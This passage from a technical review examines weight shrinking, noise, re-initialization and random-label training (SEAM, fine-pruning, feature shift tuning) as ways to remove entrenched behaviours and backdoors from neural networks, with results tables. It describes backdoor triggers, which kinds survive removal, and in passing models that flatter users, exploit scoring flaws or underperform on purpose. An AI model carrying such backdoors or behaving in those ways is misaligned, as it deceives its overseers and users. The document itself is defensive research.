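| CIFAR-10 | 67.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 25.1% | 50.1% | 58.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25.7% | 9.6% | 34.3% | 46.1% |
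| House numbers | 86.3% | 84.0% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

DASH adds no random numbers, yet it beat shrink-and-perturb, which does. So closing the warm-start gap doesn't require randomness. Which weights move, and how far, seems to matter more. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two methods used different values of λ on some of the datasets, and shrink-and-perturb occasionally won with other networks.

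In the better-tuned setup that narrowed the warm-start gap, neither method beat a fresh start. Shrink-and-perturb did worse than a plain warm start, scoring 73.0% against 74.1% on CIFAR-100. Shin and colleagues suggest that good training leaves less memorized detail to forget, so shrinking all the weights mainly loses useful features. Shrink-and-perturb also did worse than a warm start when they discarded each installment of data after training on it. This matters for removing entrenched behaviors because the owner of a large model often can't train on its original data again in the recovery step.

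Shin and colleagues didn't test DASH on backdoors. A trigger that appears in thousands of training photographs is a feature in their sense, so DASH would probably protect it as long as those photographs stayed in the data. If the data contained only clean photographs, the gradient would do little to support the trigger, and DASH might shrink the weights behind it more than the rest.

### Repeated damage in reinforcement learning

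Game-playing agents offer a case somewhat closer to removing a bad habit, because of the primacy bias that Nikishin and colleagues found. An agent stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly. Performance often collapses when the agent makes more updates per step of play, even though these should help it learn more from each step. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues argue in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* that frequent updates use up a network's ability to learn before enough data has come in.

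In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) partly randomize the network of an agent that plays Atari video games. At regular intervals, they move the layers that process the picture 20% of the way toward a random network and restart the later layers from scratch. The agent then relearns from its stored experience. They report that this let the agent run 16 updates per step without losing performance, whereas a classic agent runs one update every four steps.

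Schwarzer and colleagues then built a larger agent and moved the weights in its image-processing layers 50% of the way toward random values every 40,000 updates. Its average score over the middle half of its runs exceeded human performance on a standard set of 26 games after about two hours of play in each. Performance dropped when they removed these resets. It also dropped when they went back to 20%, both on these games and on 29 others they hadn't used to develop the agent. They suggest that larger networks may need stronger resets because they fit their data faster.

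Moving further toward a random network increases both the shrinking and the noise, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers also measured only scores, not whether any particular early habit had gone, and a higher score could come from better learning of new things. Less disruptive methods may also work. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes adjusting the number of updates to how well part of the agent can still learn, which avoids severe loss of plasticity early in training.

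### Uses in language models

In language models, researchers have mostly used shrinking and noise to reduce the compute needed for training or to keep a model able to learn. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) used both to turn a small trained model into the starting point for a larger one. They multiplied the small model's weights by 0.4, set the larger model's additional weights to zero, and added noise to all the weights.

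The method worked in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It was most reliable when the new model was about twice the size of the old one, and its advantage over starting from scratch faded with longer training. It also beat a well-known method designed to preserve the small model's outputs at the start. Even without preserving those outputs, the enlarged models regained the small model's performance within a few steps.

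Mallik and colleagues tested the noise separately while enlarging a model from 32 million to 286 million parameters. The final loss was 2.76 without noise, 2.50 with noise of 0.0001, and 2.46 with noise of 0.1. The smaller amount of noise barely moved the network, yet it gave more than 85% of the benefit of the larger amount.

This happens because a new unit with only zero weights receives no signal and passes none on, so its gradient is zero and it never starts to learn. Any small irregularity in its weights lets it start, so how far the noise moves the weights doesn't matter here. A network of fixed size has no such block of empty units. The noise might do something similar for units that have gone dormant, but Mallik and colleagues didn't test this.

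In their experiments, shrinking lowered the loss further and let the weights move farther from their starting point during later training, which fits the idea that distance helps. Still, Mallik and colleagues list the separate contributions of shrinking and noise as a question for future work.

*CoPeP* (2026) applied shrink-and-perturb to protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The model trained on a series of datasets, with one round of shrinking and noise before each. This did better than just continuing to train, but so did every other method tested, and the best one replayed older data.

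Researchers can test shrinking without noise by using weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, one for each combination of three levels of weight decay and three learning rates, and then fine-tuned each on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, the models with more weight decay did better after fine-tuning. The best model before fine-tuning wasn't always the best afterwards.

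All of these studies measured how well a model learned, not whether it lost an unwanted behavior. The report later covers trials of noise on models that misbehave or underperform on purpose, and the harm that noise does to language models.

### Noise shaped by importance

Adding the same amount of noise to every weight damages the weights that matter most. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) varied the amount of noise across weights to avoid this. They wanted a classifier to forget chosen training examples so thoroughly that nobody could tell it from a network that had never seen them. Adding enough noise to every weight would achieve that, since it makes any two networks look alike, but it would also destroy what the classifier needs to remember.

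They therefore use the Fisher information, *F*, to estimate how much each weight matters for the data they want to retain. To calculate it, they sample answers from the network's own predictions on that data, find the slope of each answer's log-probability with respect to the weight, and average the squares of those slopes. A high *F* means that a small change in the weight would change the predictions a lot.

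For a single weight that receives noise with variance *v*, the trade-off is roughly

cost = ½ × *F* × *v* + *k* / *v*

where ½*Fv* is the expected damage on retained data and *k*/*v* stands for what the weight still reveals about the forgotten data. The number *k* is larger when forgetting matters more. The cost is lowest when *v* = √(2*k*/*F*). The typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, which gives the rule

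new weight = old weight + *c* × *F*^(−1/4) × random number

where *c* sets the overall strength. Suppose *c* is 1, and two weights have *F* = 1 and *F* = 0.0001. The unimportant weight gets noise of size 10 and the important one noise of size 1. The expected damage is 0.005 from the unimportant weight and 0.5 from the important one. If both got noise of size 10, the important weight alone would cause damage of 50.

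In one test, Golatkar and colleagues had a small classifier forget 100 CIFAR-10 photographs from a single class. The original network made no errors on them, and neither did one fine-tuned on the rest of the data. A network retrained without them got 19.3% wrong, and the network with Fisher-shaped noise got 23.3% wrong, so by this measure the noise came close to the ideal of retraining. But the noise also raised errors on test photographs from 14.4% to 19.8%, and on the retained training photographs from zero to 8.0%. The researchers didn't add a recovery step, which might have reversed some of this increase.

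In a relearning test, fine-tuned networks quickly regained perfect performance on the forgotten photographs. Networks with Fisher-shaped noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never been trained on them.

Adding random noise to the weights prevents anyone from restoring them exactly, because nobody can subtract random numbers that the engineer has discarded. Moving the weights a long way isn't enough by itself, since anyone who knows that the engineer multiplied every weight by 0.4, or added a fixed number to it, can reverse the change.

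The rule is also attractive for removing hidden behaviors because it needs examples only of what should stay. Weights used only for an unknown trigger should have a low *F* on clean data, so they should get the most noise. However, the same is true of weights behind any wanted ability that the retained data leaves out, such as a rarely used language. A backdoor that shares its weights with ordinary abilities would also be much better protected from the noise.

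Golatkar and colleagues also assume that the forgotten data changed the network only slightly, so that a network trained without it would have similar weights. That is reasonable for 100 photographs. When they removed larger groups, their upper limit on the information left behind rose. If a model picked up a disposition over a long period of reinforcement learning, that training could have moved its weights much further, and noise sized for a small difference might not be enough to hide the change.

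## Re-initializing parts of a network

Re-initializing every weight would erase everything the network has learned, so most methods assign new random values only to certain layers, units or individual weights. The other weights keep their values, so any behavior that doesn't depend on the replaced weights stays the same.

### Resetting an agent's last layers

Nikishin and colleagues developed one of the simplest versions to counter the primacy bias, the tendency of a reinforcement-learning agent to fit its early experience too closely and then learn poorly from later experience. The problem compounds because an agent that performs badly also collects poor data. Their method periodically re-initializes the last layers of the agent's network but keeps its replay buffer, the store of past experience that it trains on, and then continues normal training.

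They tried this on three agents. SPR plays Atari games. SAC and DrQ control simulated robots, SAC from measurements of the robot's state and DrQ from images.

| Agent | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

A human scores 1 on SPR's scale, and the maximum for the other two agents is 1,000. Resets helped most when the agents made many updates per step of experience. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. On a task where SAC already did well, its performance dipped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps. Two standard methods for reducing overfitting, penalizing large weights and randomly switching off units during training, didn't eliminate the primacy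 bias.

The agents recovered quickly because the replay buffer still held the experience they needed for relearning. When Nikishin and colleagues periodically emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly. In one robot task, an agent without resets scored close to zero even though about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal. With resets, the same kind of agent learned to perform almost perfectly.

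An agent can train on a replay buffer full of bad behavior without relearning it, because the buffer records the reward that followed each action and the agent learns from those rewards instead of copying the actions. A language model trained to imitate its own old answers does copy them, so it could relearn the unwanted behavior along with everything else. Resetting the whole network is also practical for SAC only because its buffer contains all its past experience. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its pretraining data, and retraining on that takes about as much compute as training a new model.

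The resets still worked when Nikishin and colleagues reused the same random seed, the number that determines which "random" values a computer generates. This suggests the benefit came from discarding the overtrained weights, not from the particular values that replaced them. In a brief test, resetting a random part of the network did no better than resetting the last layers, and sometimes did worse.

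### ReDo: recycling units that have gone quiet

Resetting whole layers also destroys useful learning. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) looked for parts of the network that an agent could lose without harm. They found that more and more units stopped responding as training went on, and that deleting these dormant units didn't affect performance.

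The main cause of dormant units seems to be that the training targets keep changing. In an image classifier, the number of dormant units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed but rose when the labels were repeatedly shuffled. Reinforcement learning resembles the second case because an agent's targets depend on its own changing predictions.

Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, puts dormant units back to work. At regular intervals during training, it does the following:

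1. It measures the average size of each unit's activation (its output) over a batch of data.
2. It divides that figure by the average for all units in the same layer to get the unit's score.
3. If the score is at or below a threshold, usually 0.1, it gives the unit fresh random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

Suppose a layer has four units with average activations of 2, 1, 0.98 and 0.02. The layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average activation, and ReDo resets only the last unit. If all four activations were ten times as large, the scores would be the same, which lets one threshold work for every layer.

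The reset hardly changes the network's output, because the unit was contributing almost nothing. Its new incoming weights make it respond to some inputs again, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient and start to grow. If the incoming and outgoing weights were all zero, the unit would stay inactive, like the empty units in Mallik and colleagues' enlarged language models. Random incoming weights are a convenient way to avoid this, but other nonzero values might work too.

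On 17 Atari games, with four times the usual number of updates, ReDo did better than periodically resetting one layer or using weight decay. When Sokar and colleagues recycled the most active units or random units instead, performance collapsed.

A fixed threshold needs tuning, and researchers have since looked for alternatives. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) proposes resetting a unit when the evidence suggests it has effectively stopped firing. In a test with random image labels, this method scored between 0.886 and 0.893 across seven settings of its main parameter. Shrink-and-perturb scored up to 0.853 but fell to about 0.49 at its strongest settings.

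### Continual backpropagation: a steady rate of replacement

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) continually replace a few units instead of waiting for them to become inactive. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of each unit's utility, which is roughly its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It re-initializes a tiny fraction of the units, starting with those of lowest utility. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units would have one unit re-initialized every 100 steps.

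As in ReDo, a replaced unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Its utility therefore starts at zero, so the algorithm exempts new units from replacement for a while. Otherwise it would keep replacing the same units before they had learned anything.

Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell apart photographs of two kinds of object. Ordinary networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and sometimes worse. Continual backpropagation prevented this loss of plasticity. The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. With a standard algorithm, it improved for about 3 million time steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every attempt. Continual backpropagation, combined with a small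 penalty on large weights, largely avoided the collapse.

The researchers conclude that sustained learning "requires a random, non-gradient component". Their results only partly support this. A penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, was enough to keep a network improving over at least 5,000 photograph tasks. It also reduced the decline in the robot's performance. But in a third experiment, on a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes, the standard network already had such a penalty and still ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch. Adding continual backpropagation, which replaces some units with randomly initialized ones, closed that gap. However, the algorithm also chooses which units to replace, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

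### Resetting single weights

A unit can have some useful connections and some useless ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, therefore reset individual weights, and they rank them in one of two ways:

magnitude utility = |weight|

gradient utility = |weight × slope of the loss for that weight|

The second measure estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The method then resets either a fixed share of the lowest-ranked weights or all those below some fraction of the layer's average. It replaces them with new random values or with the mean of the starting distribution, usually zero.

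Resetting weights preserved plasticity better than resetting units in small networks and in networks with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer. In larger networks without layer normalization, the two worked equally well. The difference matters for language models because most of them use some form of normalization. In a vision transformer, an image model built much like a language model, no method worked particularly well until the researchers changed how the normalization worked. Resetting weights then did best but didn't fully solve the problem. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) similarly resets near-zero pretrained weights before fine-tuning.

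The choice of ranking could decide whether an unwanted behavior survives. Suppose a weight of 0.5 serves only a backdoor and has a slope of 0.001 on clean data, giving it a gradient utility of 0.0005. An ordinary weight of 0.01 with a slope of 0.2 has a gradient utility of 0.002. Ranking by magnitude would reset the ordinary weight first, while ranking by gradient utility would reset the backdoor weight first. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues designed both rankings to preserve plasticity, and their experiments didn't involve backdoors.

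### The drop in performance after a reset

A freshly reset agent may act badly until it has relearned, which could be dangerous for a real robot. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids this with two networks that share a replay buffer. One acts while the other only learns. At fixed intervals, the method resets the acting network and gives control to the other, so a newly reset network always trains before it acts.

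They tested AltNet on four simulated robot tasks, with either one or four updates per step. Averaged over training, it performed about 38% better than SAC without resets, 12% better than SAC with ordinary resets, and 6% better than an earlier method that resets the members of a group of networks in turn. AltNet did best in seven of the eight combinations of task and update rate. The results were almost the same when the researchers shrank its two networks until together they were the size of one SAC network, so the improvement didn't come simply from extra capacity.

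The drop matters less for a language model, because its developer can finish the recovery step before releasing the model. The developer could also keep the old model running while a reset copy recovers, but users would still encounter the unwanted behavior during that time.

### Why an active behavior survives, and a silent one may not

A reset can remove a behavior only if the behavior depends on the weights being replaced and the rest of the network doesn't rebuild it during recovery. ReDo and continual backpropagation reset units that do little. If a model often flatters its users or exploits flaws in its scoring, the units responsible are probably active and useful for its training objective, so neither algorithm is likely to reset them.

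A backdoor can be different, because its units may be silent whenever the trigger is absent. In the four-unit example above, suppose the last unit has an activation of 0.02 on clean photographs but 3 on photographs with the trigger. ReDo would reset it if it saw only clean photographs. If 5% of the photographs had the trigger, the unit's average activation would be

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 3 ≈ 0.17

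The unit's score would be about 0.16, assuming the other units didn't react to the trigger, so ReDo would keep the unit. ReDo can therefore remove or preserve a backdoor, depending on the data used to measure activity.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, had already used this property against backdoors, without randomness. They run clean examples through a network, rank the units of one late layer by average activation, and delete them one at a time, starting with the least active. They stop when accuracy on clean examples falls too far, then fine-tune the network on clean data. Deleting a unit has the same immediate effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, which is one step of ReDo.

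They tried the method on a face recognizer with a pair of sunglasses as its trigger, a speech recognizer with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a sticky note. Each cell gives accuracy on clean inputs, followed by the attack success rate:

| System | Untreated | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Speech | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
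| Traffic signs | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |

For the speech recognizer, accuracy minus the attack's success rate rises from 22.0 percentage points to 55.5 with fine-tuning and to 96.8 with fine-pruning. The traffic-sign result looks worse partly because that attack counts as successful if the sticky note causes any wrong answer, rather than one particular wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues explain why fine-tuning alone often fails. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every clean example gets no gradient from those examples, so its weights don't change. This is true even when the network makes large errors on those examples, whereas the residual argument depends on the network's answers already being right.

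Liu and colleagues had to remove between 68% and 82% of the units in the chosen layer before the attack success rate dropped sharply. Accuracy stayed close to its original level, which shows how much spare capacity these networks had. However, someone who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor is gone.

The method also depends on the backdoor having units of its own. When Liu and colleagues built backdoors that shared units with ordinary recognition, deletion alone no longer worked well. For the speech recognizer, reducing the attack success rate to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. Fine-tuning after deletion still helped, because clean examples activated the shared units and could therefore change them. It reduced the attack success rate to zero for speech but left it at 36.6% for traffic signs. All these networks were image-style and used ReLU units,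 and Liu and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other designs.

### Resetting the classifier's head

Another approach replaces the head, the last layer of an image classifier, which turns the features found by earlier layers into a score for each class. If the link between the trigger and the attacker's class is in the head, replacing the head should remove that link.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that whether retraining the head removes a backdoor depends on what share of the training images the attacker had altered. At 10% or more, the network usually represented triggered images quite differently from clean ones, and retraining the existing head on clean data, with the other layers frozen, cut attack success below 5%. At 5% or less, the earlier layers' representations of triggered images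 overlapped with those of clean images from the attacker's target class. The backdoor was then no longer mainly in the head, so retraining the head achieved almost nothing.

They then tried random heads. In one version, they re-initialized the head and trained the whole network. In another, they froze the random head and trained only the layers below it, which forced those layers to adapt to it. A third method, feature shift tuning, starts with a random head, trains everything and adds a penalty for resembling the old head:

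loss = usual loss + α × (new head · old head)

The dot means multiplying the two heads' corresponding weights and adding the results. The more closely the heads' directions match, the larger the total. The method keeps the new head the same overall size as the old one, so the new head can't lower the loss just by growing.

These are average results when attackers had altered at most 5% of the images:

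| Treatment | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Traffic-sign accuracy | Traffic-sign attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% | 97.4% | 82.1% |
| Random head, train everything | 93.4% | 43.9% | 97.3% | 67.0% |
| Random head, frozen | 91.5% | 11.8% | 95.2% | 43.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | 93.1% | 0.5% | 96.2% | 0.4% |

The treatments in the second and fourth rows both start with a random head and train every layer, but only feature shift tuning keeps pushing the head away from its old direction. Without that push, the features in the earlier layers can lead the new head back to something like the old one. A random restart was therefore not enough on these datasets, and the continued push away from the old solution made most of the difference. The comparison can't show that the random start was useless, since both treatments had one.

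Other networks gave a different result. With a pretrained vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, re-initializing the head and training the whole network cut attack success from 95.4% to 1.9%, and feature shift tuning cut it to 0.2%. Both methods lowered accuracy from 85.2% to about 80%. Freezing the re-initialized head removed the backdoor almost completely but lowered accuracy to 71.5%.

A low attack success rate after a head reset also doesn't prove that the earlier layers have lost the behavior. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points to many cases in which a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations) can still solve an old task that the network's outputs no longer solve. A new head can hide features that the old one used, and a relearning test would help show whether the behavior was removed or only hidden.

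### Forgetting and relearning, over and over

Repeatedly resetting some layers of a network can also change the layers that are not reset. Zhou and colleagues tested this with small sets of photographs, where classifiers tend to memorize individual examples. Their method, later-layer forgetting, re-initializes the later layers of an image classifier, retrains the whole network, and repeats the cycle. On photographs of flowers, it replaced 75% of the network's weights in each cycle. After ten extra cycles, accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 66.9% for a network trained for just as long without resets.

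An earlier method called knowledge evolution, which resets the same part of every layer each time, reached only 63.3%. After the first couple of rounds, the network no longer relied on the part being reset, so the resets stopped lowering accuracy on the training photographs and left nothing to relearn. An unwanted behavior could likewise survive in the part of the network that is never reset.

Zhou and colleagues then investigated which layers were improving. Accuracy hardly rose when they froze the early layers and retrained only the later ones after each reset, but it rose a lot when they froze the freshly randomized later layers and retrained the early ones. This implies that the early layers improve because they have to work with many different later layers, which favors features that are useful with all of them.

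The same experiment gives some of the best evidence that fresh randomness matters. The results were much worse when the frozen later layers got the same random values in every round than when they got new ones each time. Nikishin and colleagues' agents, by contrast, benefited from resets even with a repeated seed. The two findings are compatible if the agents mainly needed to escape a bad state and the classifiers needed variety. That variety might not have to be random, but random numbers are an easy way to get it.

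Resetting the early layers and keeping the later ones did worse than training longer without resets. Later-layer forgetting brought no significant gain on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which have more training examples.

Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect of location in a game between two networks. One network, the sender, describes an object's shape and color to the other, the receiver, in a code the two invent together. The researchers wanted the code to use consistent symbols for each shape and each color. Earlier work had periodically reset only the receiver, although the sender chooses the messages. Partly resetting both networks produced a more consistent code.

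Whether this would help against an entrenched behavior depends on what the damage erases first. In the tests, it affected difficult and mislabeled examples most. But a network has to memorize each mislabeled photograph separately, while a single rule about a trigger can cover thousands of photographs. A backdoor or a broad disposition could therefore act more like a useful general feature, which repeated relearning might strengthen if the recovery data supported it.

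### Resetting a language model's embeddings

Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, repeatedly reset a language model's embeddings, the table that turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers for the rest of the model to process. During 125,000 updates of English pretraining, they replaced the whole table with random numbers every 1,000 updates. They did not reset the rest of the model.

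The resets were meant to help a model learn a new language from little text. To test this, the researchers froze the model's body and trained new embeddings on 5 million tokens of the new language. Separately, they fine-tuned the body on English problems about whether one sentence follows from another, then combined it with the new embeddings. Average accuracy on such problems in 14 other languages was 62.7%, compared with 53.3% for a model pretrained without resets. Accuracy in Thai improved from 35.3%, close to guessing, to 59.7%. Vietnamese got slightly worse, and English fell from 86.1% to 85.1%.

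Chen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model relies partly on shortcuts tied to its embeddings, and that the resets force the body to learn something more general. The experiment also shows that a lot can survive in the parts of a network that aren't reset. The body learned to solve the problems from English examples alone and could still solve them in Thai with a completely different embedding table.

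If a disposition such as sycophancy is stored in the body, it would probably carry over in the same way. Replacing the embeddings might have more effect on a backdoor triggered by one particular word. But if that word appeared in the recovery data, the model would learn a new embedding for it, and the body's old response could return.

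## Training on random targets

In this method, the engineer trains the network on wrong answers. Gradient descent makes the largest changes to the weights that matter most for the network's current answers, so the engineer does not have to choose which weights to change, as they would with re-initialization.

The best-known method of this kind is SEAM (selective amnesia), which Zhu and colleagues designed for the owner of a classifier that may have a backdoor. The owner has a small amount of clean data but knows nothing about the trigger, so they can't target the damage at it.

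### SEAM's two steps

SEAM needs two sets of clean examples that don't overlap, a forgetting set and a recovery set. In Zhu and colleagues' main tests on images, these were 0.1% and 10% of the size of the training data. For CIFAR-10, that means 50 photographs for forgetting and 5,000 for recovery. The procedure is:

1. Give each example in the forgetting set a random label other than the right one.
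2. Train the network on these labels for one pass.
3. Test its accuracy on the same examples with their right labels. If accuracy is still above a threshold, go back to step 1 and draw new wrong labels.
4. Train the network on the recovery set with the right labels, until its accuracy passes 97% of what the original network achieved.

Forgetting stops when accuracy drops below 2 divided by the number of classes, or below 60% if that is lower. The threshold is 20% for ten classes, which is twice the accuracy of random guessing, and 60% for two classes. Forgetting usually takes fewer than ten passes over its tiny dataset, and recovery takes at most 100.

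### How a wrong label moves the weights

In the earlier example, where a classifier is 99% sure that a photo shows a cat, the label "truck" pushes the score for "cat" down 99 times as hard as the correct label pushes it up. A few wrong labels can therefore change a network that barely responds to correct ones.

To work out what this does to a backdoor, Zhu and colleagues use the linear approximation described earlier, known as the neural tangent kernel. It gives each input a fixed list of slopes, one per weight. The overlap *K* of two inputs comes from multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose we train the network on clean examples *C* until it settles. Its outputs on any other inputs *X* then change by

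change on *X* = *K*(*X*, *C*) × [*K*(*C*, *C*) + λ*I*]⁻¹ × residual on *C*

*K*(*X*, *C*) is a table of the overlaps between the other inputs and the training examples. The part in square brackets corrects for overlaps among the training examples, so that ten nearly identical photos don't count ten times. *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.

Zhu and colleagues define forgetting as the squared size of this change. The labels affect only the residual, and a wrong label makes the residual as large as possible. They conclude that, for a given set of inputs, random wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible, on triggered and clean inputs alike.

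### Wrong labels, random or not

The proof doesn't depend on the labels being random, because it covers only the class that the network originally predicted, and every wrong label pushes that class down equally hard. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use wrong labels instead of right ones, but no reason to prefer random wrong labels to systematic ones.

Zhu and colleagues also applied SEAM to classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Each review has only one possible wrong label, so SEAM trains these classifiers on the exact opposite of the truth, with no randomness in the labels. The average Fidelity (the score that combines accuracy with attack success) was still 88.3% on one collection of these models and 89.2% on another.

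Randomness might help in a way that the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose we relabel every cat as a truck, every truck as a ship, and so on around all ten classes. The network could learn this by renaming its outputs in the last layer. Accuracy and attack success would both drop to zero, because the trigger would now lead to a different class. But recovery could undo the renaming and restore both. Drawing new random labels on each pass leaves no such rule to learn. Stopping early also helps, because training ends before a two-class network has fully learned to give opposite answers. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare random and systematic labels in the settings with more than two classes, where the comparison was possible.

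### Large residuals can cancel out

The proof is also limited to showing that an upper and a lower limit on forgetting both rise with the residual, so a larger residual could still cause less forgetting. For example, if forgetting can be anywhere from 1 to 100 times the squared residual, a treatment with a squared residual of 1 could cause forgetting of 100, while one with a squared residual of 4 might cause only 4. Both limits assume that the table of overlaps is symmetric and invertible, which is generally untrue of a table that compares triggered photos with clean ones.

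Pushes from different photos can also cancel out. Suppose the attacker's class is "ship", and a network classifies 100 clean photos, ten from each of ten classes, correctly and with near-total confidence. If each photo is given a random wrong label, about ten of the 90 non-ships will be labeled "ship", and each of these pushes the "ship" score up by 1. The ten real ships each push it down by 1. If all 100 photos overlapped equally with a triggered photo, one small training step would leave that photo's "ship" score about where it was, despite the large residuals.

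In this approximation, the forgetting step can weaken the backdoor only if the overlaps differ. They probably do, because the late layers of a backdoored network may process a triggered photo much like a photo of a real ship, in which case the downward pushes from real ships would have more effect.

### The same overlap in both steps

Zhu and colleagues argue that recovery doesn't bring the backdoor back because triggered inputs are unlike clean ones, so training on clean inputs has little effect on how the network responds to triggered ones. But the forgetting step also trains only on clean inputs, so by the same reasoning it shouldn't erase the backdoor either.

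The formula has an even more awkward consequence. Suppose both steps use the same examples, λ is zero, and each step trains until the network fits its labels exactly. Write *G* for everything that multiplies the residual:

change from forgetting = *G* × (wrong labels − old outputs)

change from recovery = *G* × (right labels − wrong labels)

total change = *G* × (right labels − old outputs)

The effects of the wrong labels cancel, so the total is the same as fine-tuning on the right labels alone would produce. Under these assumptions, SEAM would do no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which it is meant to improve on.

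In practice, SEAM breaks these assumptions. It uses different examples in the two steps, stops both early, and changes the network enough that the lists of slopes don't stay fixed. Its advantage over fine-tuning has to come from these differences. One plausible explanation is that forgetting breaks up the late layers and recovery then rebuilds them from clean examples. A triggered photo of a cat shares most of its features with other cat photos, so the rebuilt layers would tend to classify it as a cat. This explanation requires the weights to change enough that the linear approximation fails, but the change doesn't have to be random.

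Zhu and colleagues have some evidence for this. They compared each layer of a network before and after forgetting, and found that the layers nearest the output had changed most, while the early layers kept many of their features.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the same approximation in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* but set a stricter goal. They count removal as complete only if the treated network gives the same outputs as one that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered inputs. They argue that, to meet this goal, removal training should push directly against the change that the backdoor made to the weights, and at right angles to the changes that taught the ordinary task. Relabeling clean photos does nearly the opposite, because it acts mainly on the ordinary task. But their condition describes a single stage of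 removal, so it doesn't rule out a method that damages the ordinary task and then repairs it.

### What SEAM achieved

The polygon-trigger experiment described earlier tested only SEAM's forgetting step. Zhu and colleagues tested the whole method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, with four network designs and two attacks. The Reflection attack blends a second image into a photo, like a reflection in a window. The TrojanNet attack attaches a small extra network that recognizes a pattern of 16 pixels.

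In all 24 combinations, attack success started above 99% and ended below 4%, and Fidelity was at least 95%. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the Reflection attack, attack success fell from 100% to 2.1%, while accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 92.1%. SEAM also lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in networks that had no backdoor, which matters because an owner may not know whether a network has one.

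The treated networks kept much of what they had learned. With 10% of CIFAR-10 for recovery, SEAM reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for a new network trained on the same amount of data. Some of the comparisons may overstate SEAM's advantage, though. A new network trained on 10% of the handwritten digits, or 6,000 examples, reached only 31% accuracy. Even simple networks normally do far better than that, so the training from scratch was probably badly tuned.

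Zhu and colleagues also compared SEAM with fine-pruning and with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger and then trains the network on triggered inputs with the right labels. The test models came from TrojAI, a competition set up by the US research agency IARPA, and the clean data amounted to only about 0.1% of each model's training data. These are the average Fidelity scores:

| Models | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | SEAM |
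|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (round 3) | 53.4% | 71.3% | 89.8% |
| Review classifiers (round 5) | 67.3% | 64.5% | 88.3% |
| Models that find names in text (round 7) | 61.9% | 67.1% | 92.7% |

SEAM took less than a minute per model, while the other two methods took more than half an hour. SEAM's advantage depended on clean data being scarce. With 10% of the training data, fine-pruning beat SEAM against the Reflection attack on traffic signs in all four networks.

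The most informative comparison is between SEAM and a baseline that keeps training on clean data without a forgetting step. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data and the TrojanNet attack, the baseline had a Fidelity of 40%, compared with 96% for SEAM. The forgetting step therefore seems to matter a great deal, but no version of the test used an equally large disruption without random labels.

### Backdoors that SEAM removed less well

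Zhu and colleagues also tried three harder kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10. In a label-consistent attack, the attacker adds triggers only to photos that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right. A latent-separability attack makes the network represent triggered and clean photos in almost the same way. A natural backdoor is a pattern that nobody planted but that happens to send photos to one class. These are the ranges of attack success across four networks:

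| Backdoor | Before SEAM | After SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 88–100% | 7–9% |
| Latent-separability | 98–99% | 22–23% |
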